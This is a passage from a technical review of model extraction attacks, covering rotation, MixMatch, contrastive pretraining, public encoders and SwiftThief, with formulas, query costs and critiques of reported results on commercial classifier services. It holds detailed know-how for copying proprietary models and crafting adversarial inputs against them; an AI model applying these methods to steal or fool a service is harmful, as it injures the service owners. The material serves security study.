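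Ten times as many queries raised the 200-layer copy's top-5 accuracy by 9.45 points. If accuracy grows evenly with the logarithm of the number of queries, rotation's gain of 1.36 points equals the gain from roughly 40% more queries, or some 50,000. The real number is probably lower, because accuracy rises faster when labels are scarce. In the experiments of Zhai and colleagues, going from 1% to 10% of the labels added 32 points. At that rate, rotation would have replaced only about 13,000 queries.

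Jagielski and colleagues quote a price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries for Google's image service, so the rotation loss would save the attacker between $20 and $75. To get that saving, the attacker has to run more than a million photographs, each in four orientations, through a 200-layer network repeatedly, which probably costs more than it saves. The method makes more sense where the service limits the number of queries or watches for heavy users.

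Extraction was much cheaper than human labelling, which Google also sold, at $35 per 1,000 labels. At these prices, 130,000 labels would cost $4,550 from people and $195 from the victim model.

The weak result for the 50-layer copy may be partly due to how Jagielski and colleagues trained it. With the same architecture and 10% of ImageNet's true labels, Zhai and colleagues gained 3.39 points of top-5 accuracy from rotation, while Jagielski and colleagues, also using ImageNet's labels, gained 0.41. A 50-layer network can therefore benefit from rotation, at least with the right settings. Zhai and colleagues had searched for good learning rates and loss weights, and also trained the class head on rotated images.

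With the victim's answers and rotation, the smaller copy reached 82.76%, a point less than Zhai and colleagues achieved without any victim, which weakens the claim that it succeeded. For an attacker who already has 130,000 true labels, careful training would have helped more than access to a model trained on a billion images. An attacker without labels still needs the victim, but could also use the better training settings.

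A stronger method was also available, in which Zhai and colleagues combined rotation with other losses and pseudo-labels to reach 91.23%. If it worked as well with a victim model's answers, it would close more than half of the 8-point gap.

The query budget also matters, because with 130 answers per class the copy already had a fair amount to learn from without rotation. Zhai and colleagues found a larger gain, 4.9 points, with 13 true labels per class, so rotation might have helped more in an ImageNet attack with 13,000 queries.

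### How MixMatch uses the unqueried images

Jagielski and colleagues expected extraction to improve as semi-supervised learning improved. To test this, they used datasets of small images, on which semi-supervised methods already worked much better than on ImageNet. They chose MixMatch, a method three of them had helped to develop.

Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019) designed *MixMatch* for a small set of labelled images and a large set of unlabelled ones. Each training step uses equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled images. For extraction, the victim model supplies the labels, and the rest of the method can stay the same.

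The copy first guesses a label for each unlabelled image by classifying two versions of it, made by random cropping and left-right flipping, and averaging the two predictions. For example, if it gives one version probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for truck, and the other 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Averaging makes the guess depend less on how the image was cropped, and training on the same guess for both versions teaches the copy to predict the same class however the image is cropped or flipped.

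MixMatch then sharpens the average, which means making it more confident. If $\bar{C}_k$ is the average probability of class $k$, the guessed label is

$$g_k = \frac{\bar{C}_k^{\,1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\bar{C}_j^{\,1/T}}$$

An attacker can apply the same temperature formula to the victim's answers, but here $T = 0.5$ gives it the opposite effect. It squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the guess becomes 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05. Without this sharpening, the copy could keep the loss low by making uncertain predictions for every unlabelled image.

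The last step before training is mixing. MixMatch pairs each image with another one drawn at random from the labelled and unlabelled images together, then blends both the pixels and the labels:

$$x' = m\,x_1 + (1-m)\,x_2, \qquad y' = m\,y_1 + (1-m)\,y_2$$

The share $m$ is random but always at least one half, so each blend counts as labelled or unlabelled according to its first image. Suppose $m = 0.8$ and the partner is an image that the victim labelled a dog. The new picture is 80% the first image and 20% the dog, and its label is 0.65 cat, 0.31 dog and 0.04 truck. This exact picture never recurs in training, so the copy cannot simply memorise it. Mixing also encourages the copy's predictions to change gradually from one image to another.

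The loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda_U L_{\text{guessed}}, \qquad L_{\text{guessed}} = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(y'_{i,k} - C(x'_i)_k\big)^2$$

The first part is the usual cross-entropy on the blends that count as labelled. The second is the average squared error over the $N$ blends that count as unlabelled. Berthelot and colleagues used squared error there because it has an upper limit, so a confidently wrong guess does less damage than it would under cross-entropy. If the copy gives the blended picture probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its squared error is about 0.016. The weight $\lambda_U$ was 75 for CIFAR-10, so the weighted error is about 1.18. The weight starts near zero and grows over the first 16,000 steps, so the mostly poor early guesses have little influence.

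MixMatch is semi-supervised but has no separate self-supervised task. It guesses labels for the unlabelled images, so it can train the classification head on them directly, but these labels can be wrong, unlike the angles in a rotation task.

### Small query budgets on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The CIFAR-10 victim is the one from the opening example, with 95.75% accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues also attacked a victim trained on the SVHN house numbers, whose accuracy was 97.36%. Both victims were WideResNet-28-2 networks, and in both attacks the pool was the victim's own training images without the labels. The table gives top-1 accuracy, then fidelity, averaged over five runs with different queried images.

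| Images | Attack | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 53.35 / 53.61 | 73.47 / 73.96 | 86.51 / 87.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 87.98 / 88.79 | 90.63 / 91.39 | 93.29 / 93.99 |
| SVHN | Plain | 79.25 / 79.48 | 89.47 / 89.87 | 94.25 / 94.71 |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 95.82 / 96.38 | 96.87 / 97.45 | 97.07 / 97.61 |

These gains are much larger than those on ImageNet. With 250 queries on CIFAR-10, or 25 per class, MixMatch added 34.6 points of accuracy and 35.2 points of fidelity. (Jagielski and colleagues write 25.18 for fidelity in their text, but the figures in their table give 35.18.) On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 250 queries with MixMatch beat 4,000 without it. That is 16 times fewer queries, the same factor as in the paper's headline claim about query efficiency, so the claim seems to be based on MixMatch, not rotation.

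The gains are also far too large to be due to chance. The figures in the table vary by at most 1.5 points between runs, and most by less than half a point. MixMatch with 250 queries was the least stable on SVHN, probably because the result depends so much on which 250 images the attacker queries.

Increasing the number of queries from 250 to 4,000 raised accuracy by only 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 points on SVHN. An attacker who wants a usable classifier could stop early, though the last two or three points on CIFAR-10 would still take many more queries.

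On these small images, the victim's answers were no better than true labels. Berthelot and colleagues reached 88.92% on CIFAR-10 with 250 true labels and 93.76% with 4,000, slightly above the extracted copies' 87.98% and 93.29%. On SVHN the difference was 0.4 points with 250 labels and almost nothing with 4,000. The victim's answers therefore only substituted for true labels here, whereas on ImageNet they added information that the public labels lacked. An obvious explanation is that the ImageNet victim had been trained on a billion other images, while the small victims had been trained only on images in the attacker's pool.

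Berthelot and colleagues chose MixMatch's settings using 5,000 labels that are not counted in the 250. They found that most settings work across image datasets, so an attacker can reuse the published values. However, a new kind of image may need adjustments that the attacker cannot work out from a few hundred answers.

Jagielski and colleagues did not test rotation on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, and there seems to be no later extraction experiment that does. The nearest evidence comes from training on true labels. Xu and colleagues got an error rate of 32.66% on CIFAR-10 from S4L with 250 labels, which would make a rotation attack much more accurate than the plain attack but about 20 points less accurate than MixMatch. MixMatch stays ahead of rotation with more labels. With 1,000, the S4L error was 22.55%, compared with 9.37% for the MixMatch copy with 1,000 queries. With 4,000 labels, rotation no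 longer beats the plain attack, as the S4L error was 15.71% and the plain attack's was 13.49% with 4,000 queries. The networks and training differed, so all these gaps are approximate, but MixMatch's lead over rotation is probably too wide to be explained by those differences.

### Later attacks with guessed labels

Later extraction work seems to have used MixMatch more than rotation. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) uses MixMatch as one of the attacks against a proposed defence, and *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)* (2023) describes it as an extraction attack with the same victim models as before.

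*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the most informative test, because the targets were commercial services. These services classified the emotion on a face. The table shows fidelity, which is how often the copy agreed with the service, at the fewest and the most queries tried for each service.

| Service and face collection | Queries | Plain attack | MixMatch |
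|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, RAFDB | 256 | 68.94% | 70.25% |
| Microsoft, RAFDB | 8,192 | 83.29% | 83.93% |
| Microsoft, EXPW | 256 | 70.25% | 72.41% |
| Microsoft, EXPW | 8,192 | 81.54% | 82.85% |
| Amazon, FER+ | 256 | 41.41% | 49.73% |
| Amazon, FER+ | 2,048 | 59.66% | 62.32% |

MixMatch helped in every case, by a little over one point on average against Microsoft and about six against Amazon. These gains are far smaller than 35 points, but MixMatch was still more dependable than active learning, which never added more than a point against Microsoft and made the copy worse at every budget on the EXPW faces.

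Liang and colleagues mistakenly suggest that the gain is so much smaller because the earlier result came from a very simple victim, a network with one fully connected layer. Jagielski and colleagues did attack such small networks, but with a different method that computes the weights directly. Their MixMatch victims were 28-layer networks.

Other differences are more plausible causes. The plain attack on Microsoft already reached 69% with 256 queries, and querying all 12,000 or so RAFDB images raised it only to 84.35%, so there was less to gain. The pools were also smaller, at roughly 3,000 to 27,000 images. Liang and colleagues pair each batch of queried images with an equal number of unqueried ones. If this means that 256 queries came with only 256 unqueried images, MixMatch had almost no extra data to learn from. The services were also presumably trained on other faces, and two similar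 faces can show different emotions, which makes guessed labels less reliable than they are for cats and trucks.

Liang and colleagues also found a drawback for attackers who want to fool the victim later. They altered images to mislead the copy and checked how often the victim service gave the same answer as the copy. With 2,048 queries to Amazon, the service agreed with the plain copy on 18.59% of altered images and with the MixMatch copy on 15.70%, although it agreed with the MixMatch copy more often on ordinary images. The difference is small, but it appears at all four query budgets they tried. They think mixing is responsible, because it smooths the boundaries between classes in the copy, and altered images exploit the places where the victim's boundaries bend sharply. Rotation does not blend images, so it might avoid the problem, though nobody seems to have checked.

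MixMatch is no longer the best method of its kind. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) describes a successor, FixMatch, as simpler and more accurate. In FixMatch, the network labels a lightly altered version of an image and then learns to give the same label to a heavily altered version, without blending images.

*Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) describes a related attack on medical image classifiers, in which the victim returns only hard labels. The attacker first trains an anchor model on these labels, apparently by plain extraction, and then trains a second copy on both the victim's labels and the anchor's probabilities for the same images. The anchor's probabilities replace some of the detail about runner-up classes that the victim withholds, but they are only the attacker's own estimates.

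The anchor and a third network, the teacher, supply pseudo-labels for the unqueried images. The attack discards any image whose highest predicted probability is below a threshold, since a wrong pseudo-label would train the copy to make an error. The teacher slowly follows the second copy as that copy improves, so the pseudo-labels can become better than the anchor's. The second copy was more accurate than the anchor, which suggests that unqueried images can help even when the victim returns only its top class.

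## Self-supervised pretraining before the first query

Before querying the victim, an attacker can also train an encoder on the unlabelled pool with a self-supervised task, then add a classification head and fit it to a few of the victim's answers. Zhai and colleagues tried this with rotation prediction, using true labels instead of a victim's answers, and it worked slightly worse than training on the labels alone. Contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to recognise two altered versions of the same picture, gives features that suit the second stage much better.

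### How SimCLR trains an encoder

Genç's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Improving Low-Budget Semi-Supervised Approaches for Model Extraction Attacks*, uses the contrastive method SimCLR, partly because many pretrained versions are available. Each training step takes $N$ images and makes two altered versions, or views, of each by randomly cropping it, flipping it and changing its colours. The encoder $E$ turns each of the $2N$ views $x$ into a feature vector $E(x)$. A small extra network, the projection head $P$, turns that into a second vector, $z = P(E(x))$.

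The loss compares these second vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If $i$ and $j$ are views of the same image, the loss for view $i$ is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $k$ runs over the other $2N-1$ views and $\tau$ is a temperature. The total loss is the average over all $2N$ views. It is the cross-entropy for a multiple-choice question: which of the other views came from the same image as this one?

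In a batch of two images, each view has one partner and two strangers. If a view has similarity 0.8 to its partner and 0.1 and 0.2 to the strangers, with $\tau = 0.5$, the partner gets a probability of 0.65 and the loss is about 0.44. If all three similarities were equal, the loss would be $\log 3$, about 1.10. Larger batches make the partner harder to identify because they contain more strangers.

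After training, the attacker discards the projection head and keeps the encoder. This works better than keeping both, probably because the loss trains the head to discard whatever the alterations change, such as colour, which a classifier may need. SimCLR trains without class labels, so the attacker still needs the victim model's outputs to learn which images belong to the same class.

### Training in sequence or all at once

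Joint training minimises $L_{\text{answers}}(Q) + \lambda L_{\text{self}}(U)$ from the start. The two-stage attack first minimises $L_{\text{self}}(U)$ alone, then minimises $L_{\text{answers}}(Q)$ alone, starting from the pretrained weights. The attacker therefore doesn't have to choose $\lambda$, and can reuse one encoder against several victims that classify similar images. The attacker can also use the encoder's features to decide which images to send before receiving any answers.

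The second stage took Genç about 11 minutes with 4,000 queries and one consumer graphics card. That time covers querying the victim, guessing further labels and training the final copy, but not the SimCLR training, which probably took much longer.

In the first stage, the encoder gets no information about which differences between images affect the victim's outputs. In the second, nothing preserves what the encoder learned from the pool, so training on a few hundred of the victim's outputs can overwrite useful features. Joint training avoids both problems in principle, and SwiftThief, a later attack, uses it with a contrastive loss.

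### A two-stage attack on CIFAR-10

Genç attacked a large WideResNet that classified 94.40% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and returned only its top class. Genç first trained a ResNet-50 encoder on the pool with SimCLR, then chose the images to query using a graph-cut function, which favours a set of images that resemble much of the pool but not each other. Fitting a classification head to the answers while fine-tuning the encoder produced a first copy.

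This first copy then labelled the rest of the pool. Genç accepted its guess as a pseudo-label if its top probability reached a threshold, which was 0.98 in the main experiments. Each remaining image took the label of the already labelled image whose feature vector had the highest cosine similarity to its own. Using only confident guesses would have left out the unusual images, which are the most useful for training the copy. Genç trained the final copy on the victim's answers and both kinds of pseudo-label.

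The table gives accuracy on 6,000 test images.

| Queries | Answers only | With pretraining | With pretraining and pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 48.78% | 84.95% | 86.00% |
| 1,000 | 68.99% | 88.90% | 90.35% |
| 2,000 | 73.13% | 89.56% | 90.86% |
| 4,000 | 83.93% | 91.01% | 91.93% |

Pretraining added 36 points with 250 queries and 7 points with 4,000. Most of the benefit came before the first query, since a single linear layer on the frozen encoder reached 82.13% with only 250 answers from the victim. The encoder seems to have sorted the images into groups close to the ten classes, so the attacker needed the answers mainly to label those groups.

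Pseudo-labels added only 0.9 to 1.5 points. With 6,000 test images, each accuracy figure has a standard error of at least 0.35 points, but the gain appears at all four budgets. The confidence threshold hardly affected the size of the gain. With 4,000 queries, a threshold of 0.98 accepted 44,328 images, including the queried ones, and 98.34% of their labels were correct. Accepting all 54,000 images lowered the share of correct labels to 92.82%. Copies trained on these two sets reached 91.48% and 91.18% accuracy, so the extra images roughly made up for the extra mistakes.

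These figures also imply that the first copy's guesses were right for only about two-thirds of the 9,672 images below the threshold. Labelling those images by similarity instead may account for the final gain, from 91.48% to 91.93%. But when Genç used similarity to label all 50,000 images in the pool, 89.01% of the labels were correct, fewer than with the copy's own guesses.

### Weaker results and doubtful comparisons

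On the SVHN house numbers, where the victim's accuracy was 94.90%, pretraining was much less reliable.

| Queries | Answers only | With pretraining | With pretraining and pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70.87% | 74.80% | 80.29% |
| 2,000 | 78.59% | 76.09% | 82.08% |
| 4,000 | 84.00% | 87.12% | 90.27% |

With 2,000 queries, the pretrained copy did worse than one trained from scratch. It gained only 1.3 points between 1,000 and 2,000 queries, then 11 points between 2,000 and 4,000, so the result at 2,000 looks more like one bad training run than a real pattern. Still, pretraining helped by no more than 4 points at any budget. This may be because many SVHN pictures include neighbouring digits, so two crops of one picture can show different digits, which SimCLR would train the encoder to treat as the same.

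The full method's 90.27% with 4,000 queries is also about four points below the 94.25% that the plain attack by Jagielski and colleagues reached on SVHN with the same number of queries and no unlabelled images. Their victim and network differed from Genç's, but a method that saves queries should not score so far below plain training.

Genç claims to outperform MixMatch at every budget on CIFAR-10, based on the accuracy gap between copy and victim. With 250 queries, the gap was 6.72 points for Genç and 7.77 for MixMatch. Genç's gap was smaller because the MixMatch victim was more accurate, at 95.75%. Genç's copies were slightly less accurate than the MixMatch copies, by 0.3 points with 250 queries and 0.8 with 4,000. For this comparison, both attacks drew their queries from the victim's own training images.

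That is a poor reason to prefer the new method. A victim's accuracy on test images limits a copy only if the victim answers the attacker's queries wrongly, and a victim makes few mistakes on images it was trained on. The encoders also differ greatly in size, with 1.5 million parameters in the MixMatch copy and about 23.5 million in a ResNet-50. The two attacks appear to reach similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, although Genç's needs only the victim's top class.

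The thesis defines fidelity but does not report it. It reports accuracy and a "relative difference", which is the copy's accuracy divided by the victim's and does not measure how often the two models agree. The two accuracies imply that fidelity with 250 queries was between about 80% and 92%, a range too wide to show whether the copy learned any of the victim's mistakes.

The encoder may also have seen the test images during pretraining. Genç describes the unlabelled pool as the entire CIFAR-10 dataset, which would include the 6,000 test images. The pseudo-labelled set had 54,000 images, which matches the 50,000 training images plus 4,000 queried ones, so that stage seems to have left the test images out. The thesis doesn't show that pretraining did the same. Any advantage from seeing them would probably be small, since SimCLR uses no labels.

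The claim that the copy does not rely on the victim's training data is a clearer problem. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the queries came from elsewhere, but the pool contained all 50,000 of the victim's training images.

### Contrastive pretraining against cloud services

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, measured fidelity and attacked commercial services as well as their own models. They pretrained a ResNet-50 encoder on the pool, added a head, and queried the images on which the copy was least certain. After each round, they restarted from the pretrained encoder, trained on all the answers so far, and chose the next images. The head is untrained in the first round, so its uncertainty may be of little use for choosing images.

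They compared SimCLR with MoCo, a contrastive method that compares views with the output of a second, slowly changing encoder. They also tried two autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. The control used no pretraining and randomly chosen queries. The table reports fidelity, and each row includes only the better of the two autoencoders.

| Victim | Queries | Control | Autoencoder | MoCo | SimCLR |
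|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 35.38% | 38.19% | 71.75% | 63.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 46.54% | 51.72% | 80.25% | 79.12% |
| STL-10 | 4,000 | 41.25% | 46.00% | 81.94% | 71.85% |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | 4,000 | 41.84% | 45.47% | 47.21% | 46.55% |
| Microsoft, flowers | 1,500 | 22.35% | 32.94% | 25.88% | 50.00% |
| Clarifai, moderation | 960 | 79.74% | 80.34% | 77.38% | 85.10% |
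| Clarifai, unsafe images | 1,080 | 50.25% | 84.45% | 58.75% | 91.50% |

SimCLR beat the control in every comparison. Against Clarifai's not-safe-for-work image detector, its fidelity rose to 95.1% with 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16. The STL-10 result is notable because the pool's 100,000 images came from outside the victim's training data and mostly showed other kinds of objects.

The gains probably look larger than they are because the control is weak. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 queries, the plain attack by Jagielski and colleagues reached 87.37% fidelity, above both contrastive copies and the control's 46.54%. On unsafe images, the control scored 50.25%, about what guessing would give with two equally common classes. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on so few answers evidently learned very little, and some of the improvement may come from compensating for a network that was too large for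 the task.

The control also used a different query selection method, but this cannot explain much of the difference on CIFAR-10, because the autoencoder copies used the same method as the contrastive copies and gained only a few points.

No pretraining method was best on every task, so an attacker would have difficulty choosing one in advance. MoCo did best on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 but fell below the control on moderation, and with 1,000 traffic-sign queries SimCLR did worse than the control, at 24.12% against 27.85%. The Microsoft models were also less secret than the Clarifai ones, because Zhao and colleagues uploaded the training data for both Microsoft models themselves. For traffic signs, they also used the training images as their pool.

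Pretraining also helped with fooling the victim model, the further attack that high fidelity is meant to support. After 2,000 CIFAR-10 queries, Zhao and colleagues slightly altered images to mislead each copy and sent them to the victim. The victim misclassified 82.70% of the images made with the SimCLR copy, compared with 58.61% and 50.81% for the two autoencoder copies. These rates include images that the victim would have misclassified without the alterations.

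### The same sequence with speech

In *Model Extraction Attack against Self-supervised Speech Models*, Hsu, Li and colleagues (2022) attacked self-supervised encoders, which turn a recording into feature vectors that customers use to build their own speech classifiers. The copy had two transformer layers, compared with the victim's twelve. Hsu and colleagues pretrained it on 960 hours of speech, then sent the victim between six minutes and ten hours of audio and trained the copy to reproduce the vectors from three of the victim's layers. They then froze the copy and trained classifiers on its features.

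The table shows the accuracy of those classifiers when the victim was WavLM Base+ and the attacker chose recordings at random.

| Model | Audio sent | Keyword recognition | Intent classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained copy | none | 92.41% | 77.91% |
| Copy without pretraining | 6 minutes | 81.50% | 60.77% |
| Pretrained copy | 6 minutes | 93.22% | 78.30% |
| Copy without pretraining | 10 hours | 93.02% | 86.45% |
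| Pretrained copy | 10 hours | 94.35% | 91.48% |
| Victim | – | 97.37% | 99.00% |

The first row is a control that attacks on classifiers lack. Pretraining appears extremely valuable with six minutes of audio because nearly all of that copy's ability came from the attacker's own training. The victim added less than a point. With HuBERT Base as the victim, six minutes of answers made the pretrained copy slightly worse at both tasks than it had been with none. Every pretrained copy got worse at telling speakers apart after six minutes of audio. The attack extracted a substantial amount of the victim's ability only with an hour or more of audio.

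Hsu and colleagues also used the self-supervised task to choose queries. They sent the victim model the recordings on which the pretrained copy had the highest self-supervised loss. With six minutes of audio sent to WavLM Base+, this raised intent accuracy from 78.30% to 82.92%.

### Starting from a public encoder

Many attackers can skip the first stage by downloading a publicly available pretrained encoder. Genç tested this on chest X-rays, using a SimCLR encoder pretrained on ImageNet. With 600 answers from the victim about whether an image showed pneumonia, the copy reached 85.73% accuracy, and pseudo-labels for another 4,616 images raised that to 88.78%. The thesis does not report the victim's accuracy on these images or a result without pretraining, so the encoder's contribution is unknown. The queries were also half pneumonia and half normal, which an attacker could not arrange without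 already knowing the diagnoses.

Raj and Varma (2024), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, tested public encoders more systematically. They sent 5,000 ImageNet photographs to victims trained for other tasks and received only the top class for each. Against a small CIFAR-10 victim, a copy built on CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with text, reached 77.12% fidelity, compared with 64.53% for a copy built on an ordinary pretrained ResNet-34. An attacker with a good public encoder needs neither a large image pool nor the computing power to train on one.

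The best encoder depends on the victim. For small victims that classified indoor scenes or everyday objects, the ResNet-34 copy sometimes did as well as copies built on much larger transformers. When the victim was a larger transformer that classified indoor scenes, the ResNet-34 copy reached only 25.44% fidelity, while a copy built on the largest transformer, ViT-L/16, reached 46.79%.

A public encoder helps less as the number of queries grows, as was the case with Genç's encoder. *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack* (2025) reports that in one CIFAR-10 setting, a pretrained ResNet raised fidelity from 52.74% to 68.3% with the smallest query set and from 68.15% to 74.69% with the largest.

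Not all of this is evidence for self-supervised learning. Encoders pretrained on ImageNet have often learned from its human labels, so an attacker who starts from one is often using labels that other people paid for. ImageNet also contains many of the animals and vehicles that appear in CIFAR-10.

### When victim and copy start from the same encoder

Companies download public encoders too, so the victim and the copy may start from the same one. In their survey, Oliynyk and colleagues list this overlap as an open question and ask researchers to state when they use pretrained models. They also found in their own experiments that copies trained from scratch did better against a victim that was also trained from scratch than against a pretrained one.

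*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two cases directly. The victim models used LoRA, which adapts a pretrained model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. The attacker knew the class names, generated artificial images of those classes, and sent 10,000 to the victim. The table gives accuracy.

| Victim's task | Victim | Copy, same encoder | Copy, different encoder |
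|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.09% | 73.23% | 50.14% |
| Everyday objects | 94.47% | 89.30% | 65.01% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.52% | 82.61% | 65.07% |
| Food | 91.07% | 80.57% | 44.53% |
| Flowers | 98.66% | 87.46% | 61.16% |

The attacker's results were 18 to 36 points lower with a different encoder from the victim's. According to the abstract, the copy reaches up to 96.60% of the victim's accuracy "even in cross-backbone scenarios", meaning with different encoders, but that figure comes from the indoor scenes with the same encoder. The highest share with a different encoder was 76.09%.

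The second encoder may simply have been worse, but results from Raj and Varma suggest that a shared origin itself helps. When the victim used ViT-S/16, a transformer with 22 million parameters, a copy using the same encoder reached 58.73% fidelity on indoor scenes and 61.23% on everyday objects. A copy using ViT-L/16, with 303 million parameters, reached only 49.70% and 54.22%. Raj and Varma report one set-up twice, with results up to 2 points apart, so differences of 7 and 9 points are unlikely to be chance. With ResNet-18 victims, however, sharing the victim's weaker encoder gave only 25.27% fidelity on everyday objects, compared with 46.23% for the larger encoder.

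The reason is simple when the victim's owner trained only a linear layer on a frozen public encoder. The attacker then already has most of the victim and lacks only that layer. If the service returned exact probabilities, the attacker could compute it, because for any class $k$

$$\log \frac{V(x)_k}{V(x)_1} = (w_k - w_1)\cdot E(x) + (b_k - b_1)$$

where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the layer's weights and bias for class $k$. With $d$ features, this equation has $d+1$ unknowns per class, and each answer supplies one equation for every class but the first. An encoder with 768 features would need only 769 suitable queries, however many classes there were. This is how Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regression in 2016. Raj and Varma's victims returned only the top class, so their attacker had to train the layer instead.

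Raj and Varma conclude that victims built on large pretrained transformers are easier to steal than those built on ResNets. Much of that difference may come from accuracy, because two accurate models agree on most images. When they fine-tuned every layer of the CIFAR-10 victims, a ResNet-18 reached 96.54% accuracy and a ViT-B/16 reached 98.33%. The ViT-L/16 copy agreed with them almost equally often, on 90.89% and 91.06% of images. On everyday objects the order reversed, with 61.67% agreement for a fine-tuned ResNet-101 and 56.98% for a ViT-B/16.

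## Contrastive losses trained together with the victim's answers

*SwiftThief* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2024) repeats contrastive training after every batch of queries and uses the victim's answers in it, whereas contrastive pretraining ends before the victim has answered any queries. The attack also tries to get more answers for the classes the victim rarely returns.

### A loss for the unqueried images

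Besides its encoder $E$ and class head, the copy has a projection head $P$, as in SimCLR, and a prediction head $G$, which the attacker needs only during training. For a view $x$, the projection head outputs the vector $z = P(E(x))$, and the prediction head outputs $p = G(z)$.

For unqueried images, Lee and colleagues use SimSiam, a contrastive method that Chen and He published in 2021. It makes two altered views of each image, $a$ and $b$, and trains the network to predict each view's vector from the other view:

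$$L_{\text{self}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{sim}(p_a, z_b) + \text{sim}(p_b, z_a)\big)$$

If the two cosine similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, the loss is −0.7. The minimum is −1, when both predictions point in exactly the same direction as their targets.

Unlike SimCLR, SimSiam does not push the views of different images apart, so the network could reach a loss of −1 by giving every image the same vector, which would make the features useless. To prevent this, SimSiam treats $z_a$ and $z_b$ as constants, so each training step moves a prediction towards the other view's vector but not the reverse. Lee and colleagues say that SimSiam worked better for them than SimCLR or MoCo, but they give no figures.

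### A loss for pairs of answers

For queried images, the attacker also knows which ones the victim treats alike. Lee and colleagues use this in a second loss, which they call soft-supervised. It pulls together the vectors of any two queried images, and pulls harder when the victim's answers are similar and confident:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \eta_{ij}\big(\text{sim}(z_i, p_j) + \text{sim}(z_j, p_i)\big)$$

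$$\eta_{ij} = \Big(1 - \frac{H(v_i)}{\log K}\Big)\Big(1 - \frac{H(v_j)}{\log K}\Big)\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

Here $i$ and $j$ run over all the views, two per queried image, and $v_i$ is the victim's answer for the image behind view $i$. The entropy $H(v) = -\sum_k v_k \log v_k$ is zero when the victim gives one class all the probability and $\log K$ when it gives all $K$ classes the same probability. The first two factors therefore measure confidence from 0 to 1, and the third measures how similar the two answers are.

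Suppose the victim answers (0.9, 0.1, 0) for one image and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for another. The confidence factors are 0.70 and 0.42, and the cosine similarity between the answers is 0.99, so the weight is about 0.29. Nearly all the reduction from 1 comes from the victim's uncertainty.

The formula in the proceedings paper has plus signs in place of the two minus signs used here. The plus signs are almost certainly a misprint. They would make the weight about 2.03, but according to the accompanying text, weights lie between 0 and 1 and each confidence factor is 0 for a uniform answer. They would also give the least certain answers the most weight. The paper does not make clear which version the experiments used.

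An uncertain answer weakens the pull even between two views of the same image. If the victim answered (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the weight between the two views is only 0.175. Lee and colleagues want this because an uncertain answer is more likely to be wrong. The loss never pushes images apart. Even two images with the answers (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0), whose highest probabilities are for different classes, get a weight of 0.11. The copy has to rely on the third loss, the usual cross-entropy between its outputs and the victim's answers, to learn to separate the classes.

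### Alternating between the losses

Lee and colleagues write the total loss as a weighted sum, but their algorithm alternates between the parts of that sum. The algorithm splits the query budget evenly across ten rounds. In each round, the attacker sends new images to the victim, trains the encoder with the contrastive losses for 40 passes, and then trains the encoder and class head on the victim's answers for another 40. The last round has 100 contrastive passes instead of 40.

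The attacker therefore does not need to choose a weight between the contrastive and matching losses. But the method is closer to repeated pretraining than to the joint training used with rotation, so training on the victim's answers could still overwrite some of what the encoder learned from the unqueried images.

### More answers for rare classes

When an attacker sends photographs of animals and furniture to a digit classifier, the victim returns some digits far more often than others. Lee and colleagues saw this with ActiveThief, an earlier attack that queries the images its copy of the victim is least certain about. The copy did worse on the digits that the victim had rarely returned.

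SwiftThief has two remedies. One is an extra loss that trains the encoder to keep the vectors of two views of a queried image close, even when one view has a little noise added that is chosen to disturb its vector. Images from classes with few answers get more weight. For a class with $N$ answers, the weight is $(1-\beta)/(1-\beta^{N})$. With $\beta = 0.99$, a class with 10 answers gets about ten times the weight of one with 1,000. The printed formula picks the noise that makes the two views most alike, which would defeat the purpose, so it probably contains a sign error too.

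The other remedy changes which images the attacker queries. The first round is random, and later rounds use the images on which the copy is least certain until

$$B - |Q| \le N_R(\mu - \mu_R)$$

The left side is the number of queries remaining. The right side is the number of answers needed to bring the rare classes, those with fewer answers than average, up to the average. $N_R$ is the number of rare classes, $\mu$ is the average number of answers per class, and $\mu_R$ is the average number per rare class.

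With a budget of 30,000 queries and ten classes, the attacker has an average of 2,100 answers per class after 21,000 queries. If four rare classes have 300 each, they need 7,200 more answers in total to reach that average. The attacker has 9,000 queries left, so it continues as before. After 24,000 queries, the average is 2,400. If the rare classes now have 350 each, they need 8,200 more answers and only 6,000 queries remain, so the attacker switches to looking for rare classes.

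To find likely members of the rarest class, the attacker scores each unqueried image $x_j$ by how close its features are to those of the images already in that class:

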